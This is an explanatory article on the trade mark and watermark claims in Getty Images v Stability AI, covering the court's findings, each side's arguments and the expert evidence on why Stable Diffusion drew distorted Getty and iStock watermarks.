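# Trade mark and watermark claims in Getty Images v Stability AI

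## The lawsuit, the watermarks and the law

*Getty Images v Stability AI* is an English court case partly about watermarks in pictures made by an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Getty Images licenses photographs. Stability AI, a London company, offers Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written instructions. Some of those pictures contained imitations of the Getty Images and iStock watermarks. On 4 November 2025, in the High Court's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that a few images from early versions of the model infringed Getty's trade marks. She found no infringement by the later versions and rejected nearly all the other claims, calling her findings "historic and extremely limited in scope".

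### Getty's business and its watermark

Getty was founded in 1995 and grew by merger and acquisition. iStock, a stock picture website, joined the group in 2006. Getty licenses photographs, video and illustrations to newspapers, advertising agencies, banks and other customers in more than 200 countries. Five of the six claimants were Getty companies. The sixth was the trading company of Thomas Barwick, a photographer who supplies Getty exclusively. That company's part in the case concerned copyright.

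Anyone can browse Getty's websites, but every picture there carries a watermark, a translucent grey banner with the name Getty Images or iStock inside it and, on still photographs, the photographer's name underneath. Downloaded pictures keep the watermark unless the customer has paid for a licence. The watermark keeps people from using the free preview. It also tells them whose picture they are looking at, which makes trade mark law relevant.

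A trade mark is a registered name or logo that shows buyers which business supplies a product or service. The owner registers it for a list of goods and services, sorted into numbered classes, and the exact wording of those lists mattered later in the case. Getty relied on five UK registrations.

| Registration | Mark | Date of registration | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK005 | GETTY IMAGES (words) | 24 July 2001 | 9, 16, 35, 38, 39, 40, 41, 42 |
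| UK819 | ISTOCK (word) | 25 March 2008 | 9, 35, 38, 42, 45 |
| UK297 | ISTOCK (word) | 29 April 2009 | 16, 40, 41 |
| UK925 | GETTY IMAGES (logo) | 29 April 2009 | 9, 16, 35, 38, 39, 41, 42, 45 |
| UK859 | GETTY IMAGES (words) | 10 December 2012 | 9, 42, 45 |

Getty Images (US) Inc owns the three Getty marks, and iStockphoto LP owns the two iStock marks. Stability did not dispute that all five are distinctive, or that long use has given them a reputation.

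### How Stable Diffusion makes an image

Stability, founded in November 2019, works on open-source AI and publishes many of its models for anyone to download. Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model. Engineers train this kind of model on a huge number of captioned pictures. They compress each picture into a smaller numerical ("latent") form, add a random amount of noise, which looks like static, and have the network predict the noise. After each batch of pictures, they adjust the model weights, the numbers that determine what the model produces, to improve its predictions. The network learns to remove noise from a picture and to match visual patterns with words.

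To make a new image, the software starts from pure noise. A text encoder turns the user's instruction, the prompt, into numbers that steer the network as it removes the noise a little at a time. A decoder then expands the result into the pixels of a picture that fits the prompt. The starting noise normally changes from run to run, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time.

The software does not look up any training pictures while it does this, and the weights are too small to hold them all. Professor Thomas Brox, Stability's technical expert, put the full training collection at around 220 terabytes once downloaded, compared with 3.44 gigabytes for the weights of the first versions.

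That collection came from the open web. In March 2022, LAION, a non-profit organisation in Hamburg, announced LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion image addresses with captions. Every version of Stable Diffusion was trained on some part of it. Some of the addresses led to Getty's websites, where the pictures carry the banner, and Stability accepted that at least some of these pictures were used in training. A model trained on many different pictures with the same banner can learn to draw a generated watermark, a new and often distorted pattern inside a new image.

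### The versions and the ways of reaching them

Stable Diffusion began as university research. Robin Rombach and colleagues at CompVis, a computer vision laboratory in Heidelberg and then Munich, published the underlying method with Patrick Esser of the company Runway in December 2021. Emad Mostaque, Stability's founder, then let Rombach and another CompVis researcher use computers outside the United Kingdom that Stability rented from Amazon. The first public versions came out in August 2022.

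Users could reach the model in three ways. Those with some technical skill could download the code from GitHub and the weights from Hugging Face (two websites for sharing software and models) and run the model on their own machines. They could also alter the code or train the model further. Less technical users could open an account on DreamStudio, Stability's website, and buy credits. They typed a prompt and pressed a button marked "Dream", which returned four pictures by default. The third way was through a programming interface, which let other software request images from models that Stability ran. Stability first offered this as its API Platform and relaunched it on 18 July 2023 as the Developer Platform.

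| Version | Release | Download | Through Stability's own service |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1.1 to v1.4 ("v1.x") | 22 August 2022 | CompVis pages on GitHub and Hugging Face | Programming interface for a limited time; v1.4 also on DreamStudio |
| v2.0 | 24 November 2022 | Stability's pages on GitHub and Hugging Face | Programming interface from 25 November 2022, since discontinued; DreamStudio from about 1 December 2022 to early 2024 |
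| v2.1 | December 2022 | Stability's pages on GitHub and Hugging Face | Programming interface, since discontinued |
| SD XL | Beta in April 2023; further releases in June, July and November 2023 | Hugging Face, and in one case GitHub (not the beta) | Developer Platform and DreamStudio |
| v1.6 | About November 2023 | None | Developer Platform and DreamStudio |

The version numbers are misleading in places. Version 1.6 is one of the latest models in the case and uses the SD XL design. An unofficial version 1.5 appeared in October 2022, but Getty dropped it from its claim. Version 2.0 used none of the weights from v1.x and had a new training dataset and a different text encoder, while v2.1 continued the training of v2.0 with a changed filter for sexual and other unsafe material. Because the versions were trained on different pictures, a watermark from one proves little about another. Both sides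 accepted that Getty had to prove its case version by version.

The High Court found that Stability was not responsible for the v1.x downloads, which ruled out one of the routes in the table. Getty had pointed to emails in which Mostaque wrote of "our" model and to links on Stability's website that led to the download pages. But the pages belonged to CompVis, and the licence named Rombach, Esser and "contributors" as the copyright owners. The judge read the emails as the ordinary language of people working together and the links as only showing people where to find the model. Getty had also given up any argument that Stability was jointly liable for what CompVis did. After that, v1.x mattered only where people had used it through Stability's programming interface or, in the case of v1.4, on DreamStudio.

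The audience was still large. In October 2022 Mostaque told the news site TechCrunch that DreamStudio had more than 1.5 million users, who had made over 170 million images, and the same article reported more than 200,000 downloads of the open-source version. These figures are worldwide, but the court was concerned with users in the United Kingdom.

### Three kinds of trade mark infringement

Getty sued for trade mark infringement on three grounds, all in section 10 of the Trade Marks Act 1994. Each requires the defendant to have used a sign in the United Kingdom, in the course of trade, in relation to goods or services and without the trade mark owner's consent. The sign is whatever the defendant is accused of using, in this case the watermark on a generated image. Under the Act, use includes fixing a sign to goods, supplying services under it and putting it in advertising. "In the course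 of trade" means, roughly, commercial activity with a view to economic advantage. Judges consider how the sign would appear to the average consumer, an imagined buyer of the goods or services who is reasonably well informed and reasonably careful.

Section 10(1) covers double identity, where the defendant uses a sign identical to the registered mark for goods or services identical to those on the register. A sign still counts as identical if the difference is so small that the average consumer may not notice it. The use must also be liable to affect one of the mark's functions, above all showing where goods come from. The law presumes a likelihood of confusion unless the defendant rebuts it, so the owner does not have to prove it, and Stability made no case for rebutting it. Section 10(1) is therefore the easiest ground to win once identity is established, but the test for identity is strict,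 and a model that generates its watermarks afresh each time will often distort them.

Section 10(2) covers the use of an identical sign for similar goods or services, or a similar sign for identical or similar ones. The owner must also show a likelihood of confusion, meaning that a significant proportion of the relevant public would believe that the goods or services come from the mark's owner or a business with economic links to it. A sign that only brings the mark to mind does not meet this test, but a mistaken belief that the owner had licensed the product can. People might naturally wonder whether Getty had granted a licence when its name appears on an AI picture.

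Section 10(3) protects marks with a reputation in the United Kingdom, whether or not anyone is confused and whatever goods or services the sign appears on. The average consumer must make a link between the sign and the mark, and the use must be without due cause. The use must also cause one of three kinds of harm: weakening the mark's power to identify its owner's goods (dilution), damaging the mark's image (tarnishment), or taking unfair advantage of its standing (free-riding). The courts require proof that the average consumer's economic behaviour has changed or is seriously likely to change, although a judge may deduce this from the circumstances. Under section 10(3), Stability contested only harm, apart from its general argument that it had not used the signs in the course of trade.

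Getty added a claim in passing off, the older judge-made wrong in which a trader's misrepresentation damages the goodwill of another business.

### From the first claim to the trial

Getty issued its claim on 16 January 2023. In a statement the next day, Getty Images (2023) accused Stability of copying millions of its pictures without a licence, but did not mention trade marks or watermarks. Artnet News' *Getty Images Is Suing the Company Behind Stable Diffusion* did show the watermark. It printed a Stable Diffusion image from the lawsuit, with a version of the Getty watermark, beside the real photograph it resembled. Stability told Artnet News that it had heard of the claim through the press. Getty formally served the claim on 12 May 2023, according to the legal publisher Chambers. By then it covered direct and secondary copyright infringement, database rights, trade marks and passing off.

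In July 2023 Stability asked the court to throw out part of the copyright case before trial, arguing that nobody had trained the model in the United Kingdom. The judge saw strong support for that view but let the claim continue because the evidence had gaps and inconsistencies.

The trade mark claim then narrowed. In November 2023 Getty confirmed that it would not rely on images generated from prompts that contained signs corresponding to its marks. In 2024 the court ordered a first trial on liability alone, and it settled on a set of sample versions and access routes so that Getty would not have to test every sub-version through every channel. Both sides ran experiments and exchanged notices of them that December. Getty put two collections of watermarked images in evidence, one from its own experiments and one of pictures that members of the public had generated. In May 2025 the court told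 Getty to pick two images from each collection for the comparison between sign and mark.

The trial opened on 9 June 2025 with a list of 57 issues, and 19 witnesses gave evidence. On 25 June, the first day of closing arguments, Getty dropped its direct copyright claims (Hersey, 2025, *Getty Images drops Stability AI copyright infringement claims from UK trial*). In its written closing, Getty called this a "pragmatic decision", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

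Getty's training claim, that Stability downloaded and stored its pictures in the United Kingdom while developing the model, failed for lack of evidence that the training took place there. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) attributes this largely to timing. Stability handed over its documents in November 2024, and in unredacted form only in January 2025. Getty did not promptly amend its case in response. Just over two months before trial, it asked to add a new statement of its training case. This was largely too late, and the judge told Getty that its early lack of information was not a "get out of jail free card". The claim then depended mostly on whether Stability's witnesses would hold up under questioning, and on the whole they did. They said that the work ran on cloud servers abroad and that no British office computer could have handled it. Taylor Wessing saw no "smoking gun" that tied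 the training to the United Kingdom. Once Getty conceded that there was no evidence of training there, the judge did not need to decide where it took place.

The output claim concerned generated pictures that Getty said copied particular photographs. Stability had blocked the prompts behind Getty's examples, and Getty said this gave it in substance what it could have won in court. Taylor Wessing, an outside firm, thought this a limited victory if the block covered only those exact prompts, and listed other reasons Getty might have wanted to drop the claim. Getty had started with seventeen works and had thirteen left when the trial began, and Stability still disputed Getty's title to nine of those at the end. Many of the photographs were arguably of low originality, which makes it harder to show that someone has taken a substantial part of them. Getty also had no generated picture that clearly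 copied one of its own. These reasons are the firm's inferences about Getty's motives, but they fit the weaknesses that the trial exposed.

The database claim depended on the other two claims and ended with them. According to Mondaq, the judge later had the court's order record that Getty withdrew its primary copyright case at the very end and that the court had not ruled on it. The ruling is therefore no authority on whether training an AI model on copyright pictures in the United Kingdom would be lawful.

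Three claims were left: secondary copyright infringement, trade mark infringement and passing off. The secondary infringement claim, which argued that the model was itself an "infringing copy" brought into the country, failed. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* discusses Getty's appeal on that claim. Getty accepted in closing that passing off would succeed or fail with the trade mark claim. With the output claim gone, the watermarks were the only remaining complaint about the images the model produced. Stability had argued against both the output claim and the trade mark claim that Getty forced the model to produce the offending images with prompts written for that purpose. The judge could now decide whether that mattered only as part of the trade mark claim.

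## What each side argued

Stability accepted that Stable Diffusion could put the Getty Images and iStock marks on new pictures but denied that this made it a trade mark infringer. Lindsay Lane KC, Getty's lead barrister, opened the trial by saying that Stability had been "completely indifferent" to whether its training pictures were copyrighted, watermarked or pornographic, according to an Associated Press report carried by MarketBeat. In its written argument, Stability called the claims an "overt threat" to its whole business and to the wider generative AI industry. Getty denied this and said that companies like Stability would threaten the existence of the creative industries if they ignored creators' rights. These statements were about the whole lawsuit, which mostly concerned copyright, and the trade mark arguments were narrower.

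### Getty's case

Getty argued that people who use Stable Diffusion in the normal way will sometimes receive a picture bearing one of Getty's marks. It accepted that many pictures have no watermark. It did not try to say how often one appears, and argued that the law did not require it to. Some of the prompts in its experiments copied or reworded captions from its websites, and Getty defended these as realistic. It said that some users might paste in a caption to get a picture like one of Getty's without paying for a licence, and that others might come close to a caption by accident, since captions describe real people, places and events.

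Getty admitted that it could not show that any of the pictures generated by members of the public came from the United Kingdom. But nobody had suggested that the model behaves differently in Britain than in the United States or Australia, so Getty said that an English-speaking user's experience anywhere was good evidence. Mrs Justice Smith also recorded Getty's explanation for the small number of complaints. Users would assume that a watermark was normal behaviour for the model, or that the model had learned from Getty's photographs, and would throw the picture away without telling anyone.

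Getty next had to show that Stability itself had used the watermark, which requires active behaviour and some control. It pointed out that Stability had trained the model, could have filtered watermarked pictures out of the training data, and offered the result to the public. Getty argued that the finished picture was therefore Stability's own "commercial communication", the courts' phrase for a business addressing its market. It said no independent trader had chosen to put Getty's name on these pictures, unlike on an online marketplace, where independent sellers decide what to list and which brand names to use.

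Getty also relied on the fact that both sides agreed nobody wants a watermark, because it spoils the picture. Someone who asks for a Japanese temple garden and gets one with a grey banner across it did not choose the banner. Getty argued that if the user has no say over when a watermark appears, only Stability has any meaningful control over it.

Getty then had to show that the watermark would mean something to viewers. The generated watermarks usually sit in the same kind of banner as the real ones and in roughly the same place. People are used to seeing watermarks on photographs, including their children's school photographs, and know that they identify a business. Getty said that some users would think the picture came from Getty. Others would realise that a machine had made it but assume that Getty had licensed its photographs for training, since a large company was unlikely to let others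 use its pictures and name without permission. This second mistake matters because even an expert could make it, as knowing why a model draws watermarks does not tell anyone whether the developer had a licence.

Getty argued that the court should judge the watermark by what was on the screen when it appeared. It said that terms and conditions the user had accepted earlier, or a technical description on a download page, should not make an infringing use harmless.

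Finally, Getty argued that the watermarks on Stable Diffusion's images damaged its trade marks. It said that Stability was benefiting from Getty's investment in its reputation, and that customers could use the model to get similar pictures without paying Getty. Getty also did not want its name on the pornography, violent scenes, propaganda and distorted figures that the model could produce. It said its watermark guarantees that a photograph or piece of footage is genuine, and that the public could no longer rely on this if the same name appeared on invented scenes.

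Getty claimed trade mark infringement under all three statutory grounds, as Taylor Wessing set out before the ruling, so a watermark too distorted to count as identical could still support a claim based on confusion or harm to reputation.

### Stability's case

Stability described the model as a tool. The user writes the prompt and decides to generate the picture, and a user who has downloaded the model generates it on a computer that Stability does not run. According to Simmons & Simmons' pre-trial summary, *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, Stability's written case was that all the output resulted from users' actions and that Stability had taken reasonable steps to prevent infringement. On this view, a watermarked picture is not a statement by Stability. Stability also argued, though only in a footnote to its closing submissions, that the use was private use by the consumer and so not in the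 course of trade.

Hugo Cuddigan KC, Stability's lead barrister, at first told the judge that the user was completely in control. When she questioned this, he accepted that he had overstated the point and that control was a "nuanced" issue. Stability could still make its legal argument, because European case law holds that a company does not use a sign merely by creating the technical conditions for someone else to use it, even if it is paid to do so. Google had relied on this when advertisers bought other companies' brand names as search keywords. Stability said that it likewise supplied a technology and that its customers decided what to make with it.

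Stability also denied that ordinary customers generated watermarks. It said that normal users try to avoid them and are very unlikely to type in a Getty caption by chance. It argued that Getty's lawyers had picked prompts to produce watermarks, and many of these were for news photographs of real people. The model cards, the descriptions published with each version, included a warning that the model was not trained to represent people or events truthfully, so Stability called such prompts eccentric and outside the model's intended scope. In its view, the experiments proved only that a determined person could "push" some versions into drawing a watermark, not that any customer had received one. Stability said that even deliberate attempts had failed with the latest versions, SD XL and v1.6.

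Stability also argued that an ordinary user who did get a watermark would learn nothing from it about where the picture came from. In Osborne Clarke's summary, Stability's case was that watermarks are unintended by-products of training and that consumers understand them as technical artefacts. Stability argued that its own name appears in DreamStudio's web address and at the top of the page, and that if Getty were a partner, users would expect to see ordinary branding to that effect outside the picture. It added that the watermark's lettering is often wrong, that the line where Getty prints the photographer's name is illegible, and that many of the pictures are plainly not the kind Getty supplies.

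Stability compared the watermarks to a badge in a photograph. In an earlier English case, *Trebor Bassett v the FA*, the judge held that cards showing footballers in England shirts did not use the three lions badge as a trade mark for the cards, because the badge was there only as part of the shirt. Stability argued that the watermarks similarly appeared because of the way the model makes pictures. It added that a trade mark normally guides a buyer's choice before a sale, while users saw the watermarks long after they had chosen Stable Diffusion.

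Stability argued that the lack of complaints was evidence in its favour. If watermarks made people think that Getty had supplied or licensed the pictures, it said, Getty would have received many customer messages asking about licensing. This argument was hard to reconcile with Stability's own view that nobody wants a watermarked picture, because people seldom ask permission to use something they are about to delete. Getty's position had a similar difficulty, because it said that users discard watermarked pictures but also wanted the court to consider people whose friends or colleagues had shown them such pictures.

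Stability answered the claim of harm in much the same way, arguing that someone who sets out to make pornography knows who is responsible for it and will not think Getty approves. It called it "vanishingly unlikely" that a pornographic picture with a watermark had ever appeared in the United Kingdom, and said Getty had no evidence of customers changing their behaviour. According to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Stability answered the linked claim of passing off by again relying on what users would understand from its terms and from the way the model was trained, and said Getty had not shown any damage.

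### The choices that shaped the trial

Getty limited its case in November 2023 by undertaking not to rely on pictures made from prompts containing its marks. Stability could have blamed such pictures on the user, since typing "Getty Images" into a prompt comes close to asking for the watermark. Excluding them strengthened Getty's argument that the watermarks appeared without users asking for them. But it also removed one of the only three watermarked pictures that Getty's experiments had produced from v1.6, because the prompt for that picture ended with the words "Getty Images stock photo". Getty could still rely on pictures made from captions copied from its websites if the captions left out the company's names, so much of the argument about contrived prompts was about captions.

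Stability also argued in its written case that pictures made by Getty's own side could not be infringements, because Getty had consented to them. By the end of the trial the two sides no longer really disagreed about this. Stability accepted that these test pictures were relevant to whether real users had received watermarks, and Getty still needed to show that such users existed.

Stability did not plead that any infringement was *de minimis*, meaning too trivial to count in law, and Cuddigan confirmed that it would not run that defence. That defence would have made the number of watermarks important to liability. Without it, Getty could succeed on a very small number. For each version, Getty had to prove on the balance of probabilities that at least one picture produced in the United Kingdom carried a Getty Images watermark and at least one carried an iStock watermark.

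In its opening argument, Stability at times suggested that the court needed to look at the details only if watermarks in the United Kingdom were "a problem of substance". That was hard to reconcile with the absence of such a defence. In closing, it argued instead that Getty had not proved that any UK user had ever been shown a generated watermark. Getty then had to win on this threshold question before anything else mattered.

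Getty objected that Stability had never asserted that UK users did not receive watermarks. Stability's Defence had only declined to admit that they did. Getty argued that it therefore needed little evidence to prove the point, and no statistics. Stability replied that Getty still had the burden of proof and that the evidence fell short.

Stability's concessions made that position harder to hold for the early versions. In its written opening, it had accepted that v1.x produced watermarks to a "non-trivial" extent in response to Getty's prompts and "sporadically" in response to others. During the trial it also accepted that there were plenty of watermarks among the billion or more pictures v1.x had produced, and that it had known about the problem. Getty thought this settled the threshold question for v1.x and left only the later versions in dispute. Cuddigan said in closing that the concession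 concerned the whole world, not the United Kingdom in particular.

Stability accepted that v2.1 users could get watermarks "without contrivance" but argued that the number was too insignificant to justify the court's interference. This was close to the *de minimis* defence that it had chosen not to run. Stability made no such concession for SD XL or v1.6, where its claim that watermarks came only from contrived prompts was strongest.

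Stability also conceded that the watermarks were similar enough to Getty's marks for the court to go on to consider confusion, and that its goods and services were similar to those in the registrations on which Getty mainly relied. It did not accept that the goods and services were identical, which Getty had to prove for double identity. Stability argued that general wording in an old registration could not cover a kind of product that nobody had foreseen when the owner filed it.

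### Where the two cases part

The judge had to decide:

- whether prompts based on Getty's captions, or written by its lawyers, were a fair guide to what real users type;
- whether at least one UK user of each version had been shown a Getty Images watermark, and at least one an iStock watermark;
- whether Stability or the user was using the sign when a watermark appeared;
- whether users would take the watermark as a sign that Getty had supplied the picture or licensed the training, and whether anything they had read beforehand affected this;
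- whether the watermarks, and Stability's goods and services, were identical to what Getty had registered or only similar;
- whether the watermarks had harmed Getty's marks or given Stability an unfair advantage.

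## Why the model drew watermarks

The two technical experts, Professor Hany Farid for Getty and Professor Thomas Brox for Stability, largely agreed on why the model drew watermarks. They told the High Court that Stable Diffusion generates what looks like a Getty watermark, often distorted, because some of its training pictures carried the real one. Their joint statements and an agreed technical primer explain how a model that stores no pictures can still reproduce part of them.

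### How a network learns a watermark

Training reduces the error in the network's noise predictions, for which Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Branding Attack*, give the standard formula:

E[‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²]

Here ε is the noise the software added, z_t is the compressed picture at noise level t, and τ(y) is the encoded caption. ε_θ is the network's prediction of the noise, where θ stands for its current weights. The formula squares the gap between the real and predicted noise, then averages it over pictures and noise levels. It treats the subject of a photograph and a banner laid across it the same way. If many pictures have a grey banner in the same place, weights that help restore the banner will reduce the error on all of them.

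A single picture changes the weights very little. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* gives a batch size of 2,048 pictures, and the software combines the adjustments from all of them before changing the weights. Many of these adjustments conflict. According to the experts' primer, training makes the most efficient progress when many pictures share a pattern, because they all push some of the weights the same way. A photograph of a politician on a lawn has little in common with the rest of its batch, but its banner matches the banner on every other Getty preview in the collection.

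To work well on new prompts, a network has to generalise, which means learning broad patterns and applying them in new settings. It can also memorise, which means using some of its weights to store one particular pattern. The experts agreed that a network can do both at once. They thought the main cause of memorisation was duplication, either from copies of a picture in the dataset or from training on the same data too many times. Pictures unlike the rest of the data also increase the risk.

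When the network draws a watermark, it reproduces a specific design on scenes that were never in the training data. The experts said that this probably requires a varied set of captioned pictures that all have the watermark. If the network had been trained on only one watermarked photograph, copied many times, it would have memorised the whole photograph, including the watermark. When the photographs differ but the watermark stays the same, the network can learn the watermark separately. Getty did not claim that the weights contained a copy of any of its photographs, and the judge found no evidence that the model had memorised one.

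The software shrinks each picture by a factor of eight in height and width before the network works on it, which may also explain some of the distortion. CompVis warned that this loses detail and that the model cannot produce legible text. The company name is the same on every Getty preview, but the photographer's name beneath it changes. That would explain why generated watermarks sometimes have a readable company name above an illegible line.

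Jang and colleagues tested the basic mechanism on SD XL. They trained the finished model further on pictures of one toy in many places and styles, with captions that did not mention the toy. Afterwards, ordinary prompts such as "a cozy campfire scene" produced the toy every time. The researchers were studying how someone might plant a logo in a public dataset, but their result supports what Farid and Brox had described only as likely, that a model can learn a repeated pattern separately from the pictures it appeared in and add it to images without being asked. The experiment cannot show how often this happens with Getty's banner, because the toy was in all of the added pictures and the banner was in only some of a collection of billions.

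### How much repetition it takes

Neither expert could say how many watermarked pictures a model must be trained on before it starts drawing the watermark. For comparison, they used *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), which the court called the Carlini study. The researchers tried to recover whole training pictures from Stable Diffusion by generating 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in the training data, 175 million in total. Different starting noise normally gives a different picture, so they suspected memorisation whenever at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical. They then compared those pictures with the training data and confirmed 94 copies under a strict measure of pixel differences, or 109 including near-copies identified by eye.

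Farid and Brox drew a range of 200 to 3,000 duplicates for memorisation from this study, but said they could not be sure it applied to watermarks. The range is a rough guide at best. The researchers recovered pictures most often when the data held at least 100 copies, but they had deliberately searched among heavily duplicated pictures, so fewer copies might be enough. They also counted copies of whole pictures, whereas a watermark is only part of a picture.

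*How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) is more relevant to watermarks. It defines an "imitation threshold" as the smallest number of training pictures containing a concept, such as Van Gogh's style, that a model needs before it can draw that concept recognisably. The pictures can all be different, as Getty's were. But the definition assumes that the prompt names the concept, whereas Getty's claim was about watermarks that users had not asked for.

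If the experts' range is even roughly right for watermarks, the training data probably exceeded it easily. Getty alleged that the developers had used millions of its pictures. The judge made no finding on the number, but a small fraction of that would be more than 3,000. The developers also trained the network on many pictures more than once. The second stage of training v1.1 used 194,000 batches of 2,048 pictures, drawn from a set of 170 million, so each picture was used more than twice on average.

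The web data also contained many copies. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate of 700 million duplicate images in LAION-5B. CompVis did nothing further to remove duplicates for v1.x and acknowledged that the model had memorised some duplicated pictures. Removing them would probably have done little about watermarks, because two different photographs with the same banner are not duplicates. Removing duplicates does not fully prevent memorisation either. In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) recovered training pictures from several newer systems, including Stable Diffusion 2.0, some of them largely intact even where the developers had removed duplicates.

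The experts' primer treats memorisation as a fault that engineers try to avoid, but the more recent *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that the training formula itself rewards it. A powerful enough model, trained perfectly on a fixed set of pictures, would produce only copies of them. Researchers therefore need to explain why real models mostly do not. This is consistent with the causes that Farid and Brox gave, but no precise theory yet predicts when a model will memorise, so nobody can work out the chance of a watermark from the training data alone. The experts said that measuring that chance would take a very large number of representative prompts, with many pictures generated from each.

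### Why "vector art" and "news photo" bring up a watermark

The experts agreed that the chance of a watermark depends on the prompt as well as on how common the watermark was in training. Some prompts often produce one and others are unlikely to. The prompt matters because of the captions that came with the watermarked pictures. Getty's websites have many news photographs, and Brox accepted that this probably makes a Getty watermark more likely when a prompt includes "news photo". The same reasoning fits "vector art" and iStock, whose library includes vector files, a format often used for illustrations.

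Users noticed the connection within weeks of the first release. In *Another training data quality issue*, posted on Hugging Face, xaroth reported that prompts containing "vector art" very frequently produced a repeated iStock watermark, and blamed unauthorised scraping of iStock's artwork. A Reddit user added "trending on ArtStation" to another user's "vector art" prompt and found the iStock logo in only one picture. ArtStation is a website where artists show their work, so the extra words may have steered the model towards pictures without the logo.

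Image software also exaggerates the effect of the prompt. At each step it makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, then moves the picture further in the direction of the difference, a technique called classifier-free guidance. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) analyses the case where a network has learned one picture and its caption very closely. Under the paper's assumptions, the prediction made with the prompt can reproduce that picture at the first step, and guidance then amplifies whatever sets it apart from the average training picture. The proof is about whole pictures, but if the network associates "vector art" with a banner, guidance would plausibly strengthen the banner too. That would help explain why a two-word phrase has such a large effect.

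Farid and Brox thought it might be harder to find a prompt that produces a watermark than one that produces a memorised photograph. A researcher can try a photograph's own caption, but a watermark appeared with many different captions. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that even for whole pictures, researchers have usually needed outside help, such as captions or access to the training data. Getty's lawyers could start from the captions on Getty's own websites.

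### The watermark filter and its gaps

*LAION-5B* (2022), the paper that introduced LAION's dataset, describes a detector built to let users leave out unsafe or watermarked material. The detector gave each picture a score, the estimated probability that it had a watermark. There is no sign that anyone used these scores for v1.1. For v1.2, the developers kept only pictures with a score below 0.5. Brox accepted in court that this plainly had not stopped the model from drawing watermarks, and he could not say how many watermarked pictures had stayed in the data.

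Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, later tested the same scores at the same cut-off. They found watermarks on 176 (13.45%) of 1,308 random pictures from LAION-5B. The detector caught 90 of these (51%) but also flagged 174 clean pictures, so only 34% of the pictures it flagged had a watermark. Removing the flagged pictures would have reduced the share of watermarked pictures in the sample only from about 13% to about 8%.

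The figures for v1.2 may have been different, because its developers also selected for size and visual appeal, and the detector may do better or worse on Getty's large banner than on watermarks in general. Still, the experts could say only in general terms that even the best filter leaves some watermarks behind, and the test provides a figure. Lee and colleagues also found that this problem is common. One newer detector found 96% of the watermarks in a standard test collection but only 52% in ordinary web pictures. Detectors also tended to mistake other text in a picture for a watermark.

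Watermark filtering also began only with v1.2, which continued from the weights of v1.1. That earlier version had already been through 431,000 training steps without a watermark filter. The filter reduced the number of watermarks in the training data from then on, but it did not erase what was already in the weights. Versions 1.3 and 1.4 both continued from v1.2. CompVis gives the 0.5 cut-off for the data used in v1.2 and v1.3, but mentions no watermark cut-off for the different set used in v1.4.

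Stability trained version 2.0 from scratch, so it avoided this inheritance. The judge accepted evidence from a witness, Mr Konstantinov, that v2.0's dataset had gone through a watermark filter. She thought the filter had at least partly worked, since Getty's experiments had produced no iStock watermarks from v2.x. The experts said that the model cards after v1.2 did not expressly mention a watermark filter, although they thought one was likely. However, the judge wrote at one point that the v2.0 card confirmed the filter.

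Dataset builders now sometimes use more than one watermark detector. *MONET* (2026) describes an image dataset whose makers removed 2.70 million images with their own detector, at a cut-off of 0.34, and about 0.66 million more with LAION's. A second detector can catch watermarks that the first misses, though some of the extra removals were probably false alarms. Scores from different detectors are not directly comparable.

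### What Stability's staff wrote about the problem

Stability knew about the watermarks before the first public release. On 28 July 2022 Bill Cusick, a prompt engineer, told colleagues that they were appearing in about one in every 20 to 25 architectural pictures. He wrote that the watermarks clearly looked like Getty's or something similar. On 15 September Emad Mostaque received an email notification of xaroth's post about iStock. The judge inferred that v1.x had tended to draw watermarks during training and that Stability had not fixed this before release.

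On 2 February 2023 a DreamStudio customer complained of getting the Getty watermark, and not for the first time. The support team called it an "unfortunate byproduct" of training on a very large dataset that included some watermarked pictures, and explained that certain words made a watermark more likely. The experts gave the court a similar explanation more than two years later. DreamStudio could only have been running v1.x and v2.0 at the time of the complaint, so the judge read the reply as an admission that the filtering for v2.0 had not fully worked.

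Two days later Tim Dockhorn wrote in an internal chat that a model still produced clearly visible watermarks when trained without "watermark conditioning". The term probably meant telling the network during training which pictures had a watermark. He was not surprised, because "It's in half of the data". The judge inferred that about half the pictures in the dataset for the next model had watermarks. That is far more than the 13% Lee and colleagues found in LAION-5B as a whole. Dockhorn may have been working with a selection with many stock photographs, or speaking loosely.

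By March the next model, SD XL, was close to release. On 4 March staff discussed a comic-book picture of a steampunk musician that had come out with a Getty watermark. The long prompt did not ask for a news or stock photograph, though it included the words "50mm cinematic film still". One staff member questioned whether it was prudent to launch a new model that produced Getty watermarks. Staff also mentioned that a better watermark detector was in training and that colleagues were "currently dewatermarking" the data.

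One message in the same chat called the picture a fluke, since the team had already removed Getty's images, and suggested that the watermark came from copies people had posted on Pinterest. Blocking Getty's own web addresses does not remove previews that people have saved and uploaded elsewhere with the banner still on them. The proposed solution was to return to an earlier checkpoint, a saved stage of training, and continue from there with the "Dewatermarked LAION". Going back would also undo some of what the network had already learned from watermarked pictures, whereas v1.2's developers had kept that learning when they continued from v1.1.

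Getty had relied on the steampunk musician image as evidence against SD XL. But the image predated the model's first public version, the beta of 13 April 2023, by more than a month. The judge found that it came from the development stage and could not be attributed to the weights that Stability later released.

The accounts of watermarks in the messages of 10 March differ. Joe Penna reported that the alpha version of SD XL was producing a watermark in every other picture, but that he had not seen one from the beta. Conner Ruhl, a software engineer, was constantly getting watermarks and unwanted furniture, and warned that people would criticise the company immediately over the watermarks alone. After a colleague received four watermarked pictures at once, Ruhl wrote "Getty outta here". Scott Detweiler, who had seen no stray furniture from the beta, thought the furniture had something to do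 with the "watermark killer", which the judge took to be a filter or similar tool.

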